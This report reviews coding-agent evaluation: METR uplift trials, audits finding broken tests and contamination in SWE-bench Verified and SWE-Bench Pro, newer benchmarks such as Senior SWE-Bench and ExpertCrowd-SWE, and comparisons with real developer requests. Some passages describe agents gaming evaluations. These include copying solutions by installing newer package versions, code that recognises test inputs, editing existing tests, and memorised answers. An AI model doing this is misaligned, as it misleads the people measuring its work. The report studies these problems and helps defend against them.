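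In the raw results, the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the developers and tasks missing from the trial were those AI would have helped most. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the data suggest a material speed-up from recent models. Both intervals include zero, so that conclusion rests largely on what METR knows about the missing tasks and on its conversations with developers, but even without a speed-up, the 19% slowdown no longer describes current tools.

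Even a perfect measurement of time could mislead if AI changes which tasks people choose. In May 2026, METR distinguished between the speed-up on the tasks people used to do, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work. A researcher might use AI to build, in an hour, an interactive chart that would once have taken days. The speed-up is large, but the project hardly benefits if the chart isn't important.

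### What human judgement costs

Automatic tests take a lot of work to write but little to rerun, so researchers can use them on every new model. Repeating the March study for a new model would require maintainers to review dozens more changes, and few people are qualified to do this. METR recruited its four reviewers by writing to maintainers it did not know. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly.

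Human verdicts also vary, so reliable comparisons need large samples. If maintainers would approve 30% of one model's changes and 40% of another's, a researcher would need about 350 changes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes the models worked on separate tasks. Giving both models the same tasks would reduce the number of changes needed, but METR's three projects supplied only 95 tasks.

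Trials need even more human time. The 16 developers in the first trial worked about 490 hours, which comes to roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour, and the confidence interval was still 37 percentage points wide. If the 800 tasks in the second trial had also taken two hours each, they would have cost about $240,000 at the original rate. METR (2026) expects such trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because developers have to do half the tasks without AI, and those tasks will take increasingly long compared with the ones done with it.

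One cheaper option is to time people only when they work with AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, proposes estimating how long each task would take without AI and then paying engineers to do it with the latest tools. It puts the cost at around $10,000 per new model for 50 tasks of about an hour each. The measured speed-up would depend on the estimates of the time without AI, which are hard to check.

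Surveys are cheap, but people are poor judges of their own speed. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

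METR has also compared two AI models with each other, so that nobody has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants can't hold back tasks in this design, because everyone gets the same one. But METR chose the task and judged it by a single number, so the experiment is much less realistic than one in which developers work on their own projects.

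## Late 2025 to November 2026: new repository benchmarks and audits of their tests

Few researchers can pay maintainers to review every new model's code, so most new benchmarks still rely on programs to grade it. By late 2025, benchmark makers wanted to address two weaknesses of SWE-bench Verified: most of the fixes it required were small, and AI companies had probably trained their models on many of them. The replacements require larger changes to newer or private code. Fair tests are harder to write for larger changes, because there are more good solutions that differ from the original one.

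### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need a change of only one or two lines. They excluded such trivial edits, and their reference fixes average 107 lines across four files. They also capped each project at 100 tasks, so familiarity with one project helps a model less than familiarity with Django does on Verified.

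The 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories in three groups:

| Group | Tasks | Repositories | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale keeps the tasks private, to check later for overfitting |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Scale publishes only the scores |

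The open-source projects use licences such as the GPL, which require people who distribute modified versions of the code to share their changes. Deng and colleagues expect this to deter AI companies from training on the code, though the companies could still do so. The startups' code is better protected because it isn't on the public internet.

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page describes four stages of construction:

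1. Scale chose the repositories, including business applications and consumer apps as well as developer tools.
2. Engineers built a container for each one in which the program and its tests would run reliably.
3. Scale searched each project's history for consecutive versions where the later one fixed a bug or added a feature, and applied the same rules to the tests as SWE-bench.
4. People rewrote the available information as a problem statement and a list of requirements. Where necessary, they added the names of the functions and classes to create. They also checked that the tests were relevant.

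GPT-5 had the best score at release, 23.3%, while leading models were scoring over 70% on Verified. The tasks probably don't account for all of that gap. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of the public tasks with a cost limit of $2. It solved 42.7% in the revised paper's main results, which mention a step limit but no cost limit.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In November 2026, Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, listed Muse Spark 1.1 as having the best score in Scale's own runs, 61.5%, and Claude Opus 5.5 as having the best score reported by a model's developer, 89.9%. Scale gives every model the same scaffold, while developers can choose one that suits their model. The choice of scaffold can change a score substantially. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the small model GPT-5.4-nano solved 37.4% of the tasks with only a command line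 and 52.1% with OpenAI's Codex scaffold.

### Briefs that no colleague would send

OpenAI had left unclear issues out of Verified. Scale kept changes with unclear descriptions and had people add the missing information. One task began as a commit message, "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)", with no further description. The benchmark's version has a title, an explanation of the fault, its effect on users, steps to reproduce it, the expected behaviour and a reference to the file format's specification.

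The requirements go further, because the people who wrote them worked from the tests. If a test checks for an exact error message, a requirement includes it. This would have fixed the scikit-learn task in which the agent could not know the wording of a warning, but it also settles decisions that a developer would normally make. For a task from Open Library, a website that catalogues books, the request is about 6,000 characters long. It specifies a function called `stage_from_google_books` to add to a particular file, lists the data fields to save, and explains what to do if a search returns more than one book.

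Deng and colleagues measured how much this help matters. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks under the cost limit when given the full brief, but 8.4% when given only the problem statement. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%.

They attribute the fall to tests that reject valid solutions when the agent has more freedom. That is surely part of the cause, since an agent can't guess the name of every function. But some agents may also have misjudged what to build. People would have to read the rejected solutions to tell the two apart. Until then, these tests can't give a meaningful score for the short request, and the score for the long one measures how well an agent carries out somebody else's plan.

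### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified, which it had helped create. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

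They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, mostly unfair tests. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular implementation. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task text never mentioned. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. If no agent could solve these 82 tasks fairly, the highest possible score on the benchmark would be about 84%, not far above the scores models already had.

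One of these tasks comes from SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that the function missed the solution x = 0 for a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17. Zero is a solution because 289 is 17 × 17, so 0⁵ and 289 both leave no remainder when divided by 17.

An agent can fix this by checking whether a is a multiple of p and, if so, including zero among the answers. But the original pull request fixed three issues and also extended the function to values of p that aren't prime. The task text contains only the issue about zero, while the hidden tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix but failed the tests for the other issues.

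The task had passed both SWE-bench's automatic checks and the human review in 2024. A maintainer reading the pull request would have seen the three issue numbers at the top, but the agent sees neither the pull request nor its tests.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new Django option called `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned about the option from a later version of Django.

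OpenAI looked for more cases by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of at least some tasks or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce a task's description and the exact code change when given only the task's identification number. This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained, because a model that has memorised a fix may also be able to work it out.

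The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may also have had a strategic reason to drop Verified, because contamination can make rivals look better. However, OpenAI reported contamination in its own model too, and anyone can check the faulty tasks it published.

### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It had found some contamination there too, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. By July 2026, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

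OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind that decision. An automatic filter examined the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

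It again found overly strict tests and missing requirements, even though Scale had paid people to prevent both. Some requests pointed agents towards the wrong behaviour. Other tasks' tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose inadequate test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

The engineers' figures imply that about a quarter of the benchmark's tasks have faults that would tend to make a good solution fail. If good solutions always failed those tasks, no model could score much above 75% without knowing the answers. But the best model had already reached 80.3%, so some agents must have passed tasks that the engineers considered broken, perhaps by correctly guessing conventional names or remembering the original code. November's score of 89.9% is even harder to interpret.

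The audit may also have missed faults, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for generating additional tests and reports that the method could strengthen the tests for 64.7% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The rate was similar on Verified, although the best agent's score there was 33 points higher. Pro's tasks were larger and harder, but their tests were not more thorough. However, some missing tests don't matter to users, and an added test can be too strict.

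OpenAI traces the faults to the source of the tasks. Issues and pull requests come from collaboration, often after long discussions between contributors and maintainers. Developers write tests to confirm a particular change and don't design them to grade other solutions. The description, code and tests made sense together to the people involved, but they don't automatically make a fair benchmark task. OpenAI therefore called for benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically for evaluation.

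### ExpertCrowd-SWE: new tickets and partial credit

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 tasks built by Toptal, a network of freelance professionals. Engineers chose projects they knew and wrote requests for changes that had no published solution. The tasks cover 87 projects and 11 programming languages. The median request has 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Toptal keeps 76 of the tasks private.

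The tickets describe what the engineer wants but not how to do it. The agent may have to learn the project's unwritten conventions by reading its code, but ticket authors must supply any fact it needs that isn't in the repository. Each author also writes the grader, which mostly checks behaviour through the program's public interface so that it doesn't depend on the names of internal functions.

An agent can earn partial credit. Each criterion i has a weight wᵢ, the weights add up to 1, and the agent's score on the criterion is cᵢ, between 0 and 1. The result for one attempt is

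- 0 if the change fails a "gate", such as a rule against editing the project's own tests;
- the smaller of Σwᵢcᵢ and a fixed cap if it fails a "blocker", a criterion that the author considers essential;
- Σwᵢcᵢ otherwise.

In the billing example, correct totals on new invoices might be worth 0.5, matching totals in the accounts 0.3, and unchanged totals on reprinted old invoices 0.2. An agent that gets everything right except the old invoices scores 0.8, or 0.6 if the author made old invoices a blocker with a cap of 0.6. The agent scores 0 if it also edited the existing tests and a gate forbids that.

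Toptal tested the graders as well. Every reference solution had to score exactly 1, and both the untouched code and a change that only added a comment had to score 0. For 35 tasks, the grader also had to accept a different valid solution, and for 30 it had to reject a deliberate cheat, such as code that recognises the test inputs.

Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. These scores include partial credit, so they aren't resolve rates. Only 26.6% of Opus 5.5's attempts earned full credit, and it earned full credit in all five attempts on just nine tasks. Partial credit helps to distinguish weaker models, nearly all of which would score between 1% and 4% if only complete solutions counted. But a company can't ship an incomplete change, so the full-credit rate is closer to what a user would care about.

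Vrdoljak and colleagues say that blockers and gates represent what a maintainer would refuse to merge. About one attempt in ten lost credit because of them. Blockers and gates let an automatic grader apply part of a reviewer's judgement, but only to faults that the author anticipated. Nobody has shown that maintainers would accept the changes that earn full credit.

The scoring is also slightly lenient, because Toptal discarded and reran attempts that reached the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. A user would probably count those attempts as failures.

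### SnowPR: real changes that agents can mostly make

Scores on ExpertCrowd-SWE are low partly because Toptal selected the final 100 tasks for their difficulty for current models. Task authors tried out each task on Claude Opus 5. Toptal encouraged them to combine two kinds of work, such as improving performance and handling errors, because tasks with only one kind were usually too easy, even though such tasks are common in a developer's ordinary week.

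Snowflake, a data software company, took 65 tasks from changes its own engineers had written and merged. All but three come from a single private codebase with 17 million lines of code, not counting tests, about 39 times as many as the average SWE-bench repository. The reference changes average 262 lines across four files. The agents could use the guidance Snowflake keeps in its repository for coding agents, which gave them some of the context an employee would have.

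Snowflake expected 43 of the 65 tasks to be hard, but its best agent, which ran Claude Opus 5, solved 62 of the 65 at least once in three attempts. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the newer Opus 5.5 completely solved only 47 of 100 tasks at least once in five attempts. The grading and scaffolds differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it does show that tasks from a large private codebase need not be harder than tasks people invent for public projects.

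Other private code has proved more difficult. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports a best result of 38.8% on ten tasks drawn from companies' production code. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the startups' tasks. Scale Labs considers the startups' tasks a more realistic measure of how well models handle unfamiliar code, but they may just be harder for reasons unrelated to the code being private.

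SnowPR is also a selective sample of Snowflake's work. In its largest search, Snowflake started with 13,965 changes from one month. Simple rules reduced these to 4,218, which a language model scored for difficulty and suitability for grading. AI agents inspected 384 of the best candidates and passed 84, and people reviewed every task built from them. Snowflake rejected changes whose tests required exact wording or more information than a description could reasonably give. The descriptions also have to name any new classes or methods that the hidden tests need. So even within one company, fair grading meant telling the agent some of the answer and leaving out work that was hard to specify.

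Snowflake also uses SnowPR to develop and promote its own coding agent, Cortex Code. The agent that solved 62 tasks was an internal version of it. Snowflake reports that, with the same model, this version passed about as many attempts as Claude Code and Cursor at a lower cost. Outsiders can't check the comparison because the code is private, and Snowflake chose the tasks and conditions, so the ranking of the agents calls for caution. These concerns matter less for judging how difficult the tasks are, since the competing products did about as well.

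### Senior SWE-Bench: tests written after the solution

ExpertCrowd-SWE and SnowPR both rely on tests that somebody wrote before seeing the agent's code. *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) has an AI agent write some of its tests after seeing the code. Snorkel AI, which makes data and benchmarks for AI, developed it with researchers from Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its 100 tasks come from 12 projects' pull requests dated February 2026 or later, after the training cutoffs of most of the tested models.

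The requests resemble messages to a colleague, though Snorkel AI wrote them for the benchmark rather than collecting them from developers. In one, an engineer complains that a database's backlog keeps growing in production although everything else seems to work, mentions when this tends to start, and asks the agent to find the cause. The message is 549 characters long and names no functions. Snorkel contrasts it with a 5,888-character SWE-Bench Pro request for a different task.

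One task asks the agent to extend Harbor, a program for running AI benchmarks, so that a test can have several steps. The original developer stored the steps in a folder called `steps`, but `phases` would have worked equally well. A conventional test would need the request to specify the name. Snorkel instead grades new features as follows:

1. An expert writes a recipe that describes what to check. For Harbor, this includes whether the steps run in order and whether the program combines their results correctly.
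2. The coding agent finishes its work without seeing the recipe.
3. A second agent, the "validation agent", reads the recipe and the new code, and writes test scripts that fit the names and structure in that code.
4. A language model reviews the scripts and can ask for corrections.
5. The scripts run on several inputs, like ordinary tests, with no AI involved in the verdict.

Conventional tests still check features that already existed, because their names are known. Snorkel also limits tests to checking the requested behaviour, codebase conventions that affect how the program works, and general good practice with no reasonable alternative. An agent can fail for building a new login system when the project already has one, but not for choosing a different folder name.

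A pass on these tests counts towards the "basic" solve rate. For a "tasteful" solve, the change must also satisfy a task-specific checklist, avoid excessive code, and score above 2 out of 5 for quality and for fit with the codebase. Snorkel averages these scores from two language models. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest tasteful solve rate, at 39.3%, and a basic solve rate of 61.8%.

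To check whether low scores came from requests that were too vague, Snorkel wrote versions of the tasks with additional hints. Agents solved all but about five of these, so most tasks are at least possible.

Recent tasks did not fully prevent copying. Snorkel blocks access to GitHub, but agents can still install packages, so an agent may install a newer version of the project it is working on, unpack it and copy the solution. Snorkel therefore keeps half the tasks private and watches for differences between public and private scores.

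### Who checks the AI grader?

Adaptive tests remove the need to tell the agent being tested what to call its functions. Because the tests run the code, a solution can't pass merely by looking plausible. The validation agent typically adds only 11% to the time and 6% to the number of tokens.

But someone now has to establish that the validation agent writes fair tests. Snorkel AI spent most of the project's development making this process reliable, after its first assumption, that a strong coding agent could do it from a single prompt, proved wrong. Snorkel says the tests can still wrongly reject solutions, for example when a test assumes a web address or data format that the request left open. OpenAI found the same fault in the human-written tests, though it should be rarer when the test's author can see the solution.

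For each feature task, the validation agent tests the reference solution three times and an empty change three times. Snorkel rejects the task unless the reference always passes and the empty change always fails. Three runs can miss an unreliable grader, since one that wrongly fails the reference in one run out of ten will still pass it all three times in about 73% of cases. These two checks also don't cover the hardest solutions to grade, which are valid but unusual, or almost right. Snorkel tries several reference solutions for this reason, and Toptal's cheats and alternative solutions serve the same purpose.

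Judging quality leaves more to the AI, because no test decides the result. The choice of standard can reverse a ranking. In July 2026, Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, compared four models. GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate and the lowest tasteful rate. This may reflect a real weakness, since the maintainers in METR's study had also found the code of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5, worse than its test results suggested. But the scores had changed considerably by November:

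| Model | Basic, July | Basic, November | Tasteful, July | Tasteful, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 53.7% | 29.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 44.2% | 25.0% | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 50.5% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 52.6% | 15.9% | 29.5% |

The four models are the same, so the changes probably come from the tasks, the graders or the way Snorkel ran the tests. GPT-5.5 went from 13 points behind Fable 5 to 5 points behind on tasteful solves. With a fixed set of tests, researchers can rerun an old model and expect roughly the same score. An AI grader has to stay fixed too, but it may then become too weak to detect the mistakes of newer models. Snorkel's validation agent uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is much weaker than the models at the top of its leaderboard.

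Other benchmark makers give AI a smaller part in grading. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, AI-judged criteria account for 0.85% of the total weight, because Vrdoljak and colleagues were concerned about bias and reliability. Snowflake used a language model to filter tasks but not to score solutions. It also had a model predict how often agents would solve each of 51 tasks, and the predictions were only weakly related to the results (a rank correlation of 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Predicting difficulty is a different skill from grading, but the result is a reason to check a model's judgement before trusting it.

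*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) found that AI-written checklists agreed with test results and also identified unnecessary edits and unhandled special cases in code that had passed. Researchers need people to judge the same changes to find out whether such objections are right. Snorkel says it calibrated its quality thresholds against human reviewers. Toptal plans to have an independent judge review a sample of attempts and to publish how often the judge disagrees with the benchmark's graders.

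## August to November 2026: comparing benchmark requests with what developers ask

Researchers need records of developers using coding agents to find out how closely requests like those in Senior SWE-Bench resemble real ones, and several collections appeared in 2026. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes almost 18,000 sessions from developers who let a tool record their work on public projects. The most common specific request was for help understanding existing code (18% of prompts). Creating new code and debugging accounted for 12% each. In about half of all turns, the developer corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it.

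A language model labelled these prompts, and developers who publish their sessions are early adopters, so the shares may differ elsewhere.

### What real requests leave out

For their benchmark RealSWE, Kim and colleagues used an earlier version of this collection, which had 5,851 sessions. They took the first request in each session and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or debugging, the two kinds of work that repository benchmarks mostly contain. After removing text that users had not written, they compared the remaining 718 requests with 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

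They divided the content of a bug report into five categories: the problem, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the problem, the software environment, and anything else, such as links or dates. A feature request has only three: the feature, the motivation for it, and anything else. GPT-5.4 did the sorting, and people checked samples of its work. The table shows how often each supporting category appeared:

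| Information | Real requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs: desired behaviour | 5% | 74% |
| Bugs: steps to reproduce | 9% | 67% |
| Bugs: software environment | 3% | 26% |
| Features: motivation | 9% | 96% |

About 88% of real requests contain only a problem or a wanted feature, with at most a link or similar detail added, compared with 7% of benchmark tasks. In tone, 87% of real requests are casual, while 94% of benchmark tasks are formal. Length differs less. Real requests average 1,427 characters, while the averages for four benchmarks range from 1,672 to 2,776.

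The 88% covers only requests that people typed themselves. Of the 1,589 first requests, 523 were plans that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written. Kim and colleagues reasonably removed these because they were studying how people write. But about a third of the sessions began with such a plan, so detailed requests are more common in current practice than the 88% suggests.

### One bug report in two forms

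To measure the effect on scores, Kim and colleagues made several versions of each task. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences of the original description into the categories without changing them. The researchers could then leave out any category and have the model rewrite the rest in a casual style, keeping code and error messages intact. The repository, reference fix and hidden tests were the same in every version.

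One task concerns Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In paraphrase, the two forms contain the following:

| Information | Full report | Short request |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The interactive range selector stretches the horizontal axis to include zero | The same fault, worded as an instruction to fix it |
| Desired behaviour | The axis should keep its limits | Left out |
| Steps to reproduce | Code that triggers the fault | Left out |
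| Environment | Software versions | Left out |
| Anything else | A note for a particular contributor | Kept |

A developer can easily guess the desired behaviour here. It would be harder with the billing program, where "tax is off by a few cents" leaves out which rounding rule the company wants.

This method works only if the original description contains every category or the researchers can supply any that are missing. They could take the software environment from the task's container, but they couldn't invent a motivation. 381 tasks remained, of which 192 were bug fixes and 189 were feature requests. These were somewhat harder than the tasks left out, so the selection did not favour easy work.

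### Which missing information matters

With the short requests, the share of tasks solved fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points across the seven models. The strongest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and the weakest, MiniMax M3, from 34.1% to 30.1%. The average drop is slightly smaller than the 8 percentage points that METR associated with a one-point increase in messiness.

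In the middle of the ranking, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The three had been within one point on the full descriptions, so a small difference in how much their scores changed was enough to reorder them. The new order could still affect a buyer's choice, because MiMo V2.5 Pro cost about 40% as much per task as Qwen3.7 Plus.

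Kim and colleagues then removed the categories one at a time for four of the models. Casual wording by itself had no consistent effect. For bug fixes, removing the extra details, the environment and the steps to reproduce lowered scores by only 1.8 points in total, but removing the desired behaviour as well lowered them by another 8. For feature requests, removing the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was statistically significant for only one model.

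Some of the 8 points may come from hidden tests that accept only one of several reasonable behaviours. Kim and colleagues didn't separate these cases from real misjudgements. They suggest that agents should ask about the desired behaviour before starting, which their experiment did not allow.

Scores fell by 3.7 points overall on feature requests, compared with 9.1 on bug fixes, partly because a feature request already describes the wanted behaviour. For tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the description also included requirements that people had written with the tests in view, and agents still received any list of function names. Many of the short feature requests were therefore probably more precise than what a colleague would type.

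Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about which details help. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, they labelled the 441 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified by hand and ran three models on them. After allowing for factors such as the size of the fix, success rates were highest for reports that suggested a fix. The researchers also removed one kind of information at a time from 65 especially complete reports. Removing suggested fixes significantly lowered the success rate, and also removing clues to the fault's location lowered it most. Removing the description of the expected behaviour made no significant difference.

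The two results may be compatible. RealSWE has no separate category for suggested fixes, so GPT-5.4 may have counted some of them as desired behaviour. Expected behaviour may also matter less when the report still includes a suggested fix, as all 65 reports in the experiment did. With so few reports, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

### Questions, plans and reviews in JetBrains sessions

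RealSWE changes the wording of coding tasks but leaves out everything else that developers ask for. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, JetBrains researchers Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) analysed 4,782 whole sessions in which software engineers used a coding agent in the company's code editors. About half of the sessions consisted of a single message. The researchers concentrated on the third of sessions that had at least three messages.

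In these longer sessions, developers asked for a bug fix in 26% of messages and a new feature in 19%. These two categories make up 94% of SWE-Bench Pro. General programming questions made up 10% of the messages, and questions about the project's own code made up 6%. Developers also asked agents to plan changes, review code, refactor it and run commands.

They often switched between these requests. With the billing program, a developer might ask where it calculates tax, then ask for a plan, then for the change, and finally for a review of the result. A benchmark task usually contains only the request for the change.

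A language model assigned the categories. When Slinko and colleagues had three models classify the same 100 sessions, pairs of models agreed on 76% of the labels on average. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but misclassification is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between 45% and 94%.

### Why there is no single realistic mix

Slinko and colleagues applied the same classifier to three public collections of coding sessions, and the results differed from those for the JetBrains data and from each other. SWE-chat contained mostly requests to run or plan something. DataClaw had many short operational commands. SpecStory was closest to the JetBrains data but had more planning.

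They conclude that no mix of tasks is realistic for all coding agents. A benchmark maker should say which users and product the benchmark represents, measure what those users ask for, and include the date, because habits change. The choice of sessions also matters, since the JetBrains data would look quite different if the researchers had included the half of sessions with only one message.

To compare a benchmark with its intended users, they propose a score from 0 to 100:

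Alignment = 100 × (L × T × R)^(1/3)

L measures similarity in session length, T in the types of request, and R in the switches from one type to the next. Each is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks score 0 against the longer JetBrains sessions, because every task has one message and every session has at least three. When the researchers split the tasks into three messages, L rose to 0.49, T was 0.74 and R was 0.58, which gives a score of 59.6. Adding questions about the code raised the score to 77.8.

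The score measures only how closely a benchmark's requests resemble what developers ask. A benchmark could match the most common requests perfectly and still leave out rare ones that do serious damage, such as a command that deletes data. Slinko and colleagues recommend separate tests for those. They also point out that nobody yet has a clear way to automatically check answers to planning and code review requests.

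The differences between the four collections support the main claim, although some may come from how each collection gathered its sessions. The same problem limits RealSWE, because its standard for a realistic request is based on SWE-chat alone.

### Splitting 700 tasks into steps

The JetBrains researchers also tested whether a longer conversation changes the result. A language model split each of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into three messages, which together had to contain every original requirement and nothing new. The agent received the next message after finishing work on the previous one, and the researchers ran the usual tests on the final code.

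They ran four models three times in each format. The split version roughly doubled the cost. Success rose for some models and fell for others, but these changes were mostly no larger than the variation between runs. For three of the models, they also ran a version that put the three rewritten parts back into one message, to separate the effect of the rewriting from that of the conversation. They did no significance tests, so a small effect on success remains possible.

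Large differences between benchmark requests and real ones therefore changed scores modestly, both here and in RealSWE. But both experiments used tasks that already had clean tests and a detailed description. Kim and colleagues left out about two thirds of their candidate tasks, mainly because the description lacked information, and the JetBrains agents eventually received every requirement. Neither experiment covers work that nobody could have turned into such a task, which is where vague requests could do the most harm.

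### When the user responds

A coding agent can take a hundred steps, reading files and running commands, while the request stays the same. *SWE-Together* (2026) distinguishes this kind of interaction from a conversation in which the user corrects the agent or reveals new requirements. The split tasks have several user messages, but these were all written in advance, so they don't depend on what the agent does.

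The effect can be much larger when they do. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI converted 75 tasks from existing benchmarks into conversations and kept the original graders. A language model plays a developer who begins with a vague request, inspects the agent's code and adds requirements one at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks with the full description and 26.7% in conversation. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%.

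Unlike the agents in the JetBrains pilot, these agents could submit before hearing every requirement. Raghavendra and colleagues also chose tasks with many layers of requirements. Forgotten requirements and technical mistakes each made up about a third of the causes of failure. In another 12%, the simulated user never mentioned something the solution needed to pass grading, so part of the drop is an error in the benchmark.

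Conversation can also help an agent by giving it more attempts. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Tencent, gave 11 agents 72 bug-fixing tasks and ran the tests after every turn. A simulated user then based its next message partly on the test results. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in one turn, 31.9%, while GPT-6 Astra solved 12.5%. By the eighth turn, Astra was ahead with 81.9%, against 76.4% for Fable 5.1. The later scores are probably somewhat inflated, since a real user may not notice every problem that hidden tests detect.

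Wu and colleagues modelled the simulated user on 20,859 sessions from a commercial coding assistant. Its messages can be clear or vague, and it may suggest a correct cause, a wrong one or none. They scored each task by how quickly the agent solved it:

Score = (K + 1 − k) / K

K is the maximum number of turns and k is the number used, counting a turn that changes no code as half. Solving a task in the second of five turns scores 0.8, and failing scores 0. On 50 tasks, Astra averaged 0.66 with a simulated user who was always clear and correct, and 0.58 with the more realistic one. With the realistic user, Claude Opus 5 averaged only 0.02 lower and Kimi K3 slightly higher. A perfectly helpful simulated user can therefore make some agents look better than they would at work.

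A vague user may also lead an agent to break code in ways that checking only the requested fix would miss. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) describes a case in which an agent working for such a user fixed the intended bug but rewrote so much other code that ten previously passing tests failed. This was a single task with an older model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### What the benchmarks in model reports cover

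The records of real sessions make it possible to see what is missing from the benchmarks that AI companies quote. These are the nine that Berndt and colleagues examined in their study of construct validity:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Work |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 | Large changes to existing projects |
| FrontierCode | 150 | Changes specified by project maintainers |
| FrontierSWE | 34 | Implementation, optimisation, scientific computing, visual reasoning and AI research |
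| SWE-Atlas | 284 | Questions about code, writing tests, refactoring |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | Issues in nine programming languages |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619 | JavaScript issues that include images or videos |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,865 | Bug fixes and new features |
| Terminal-Bench | 66 | Command-line work |
| Vibe Code Bench | 100 | Web applications built from a description |

Most of these tasks require new or changed code. SWE-Atlas is the clearest exception, with 124 questions about existing code, but only the GPT-6 Astra report uses that part. None of the nine has a category for planning a change or reviewing someone else's code.

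Many of the benchmarks also lack the information needed to break down a score. Berndt and colleagues could check the seven that had enough public data. Six identify the repository for each task, four give the programming language and two give some measure of difficulty. SWE-Bench Pro only marks some tasks as hard, while Terminal-Bench estimates how long an expert would need, which is the kind of figure METR's method requires. For the others, someone would have to time people or estimate task lengths before calculating a time horizon.

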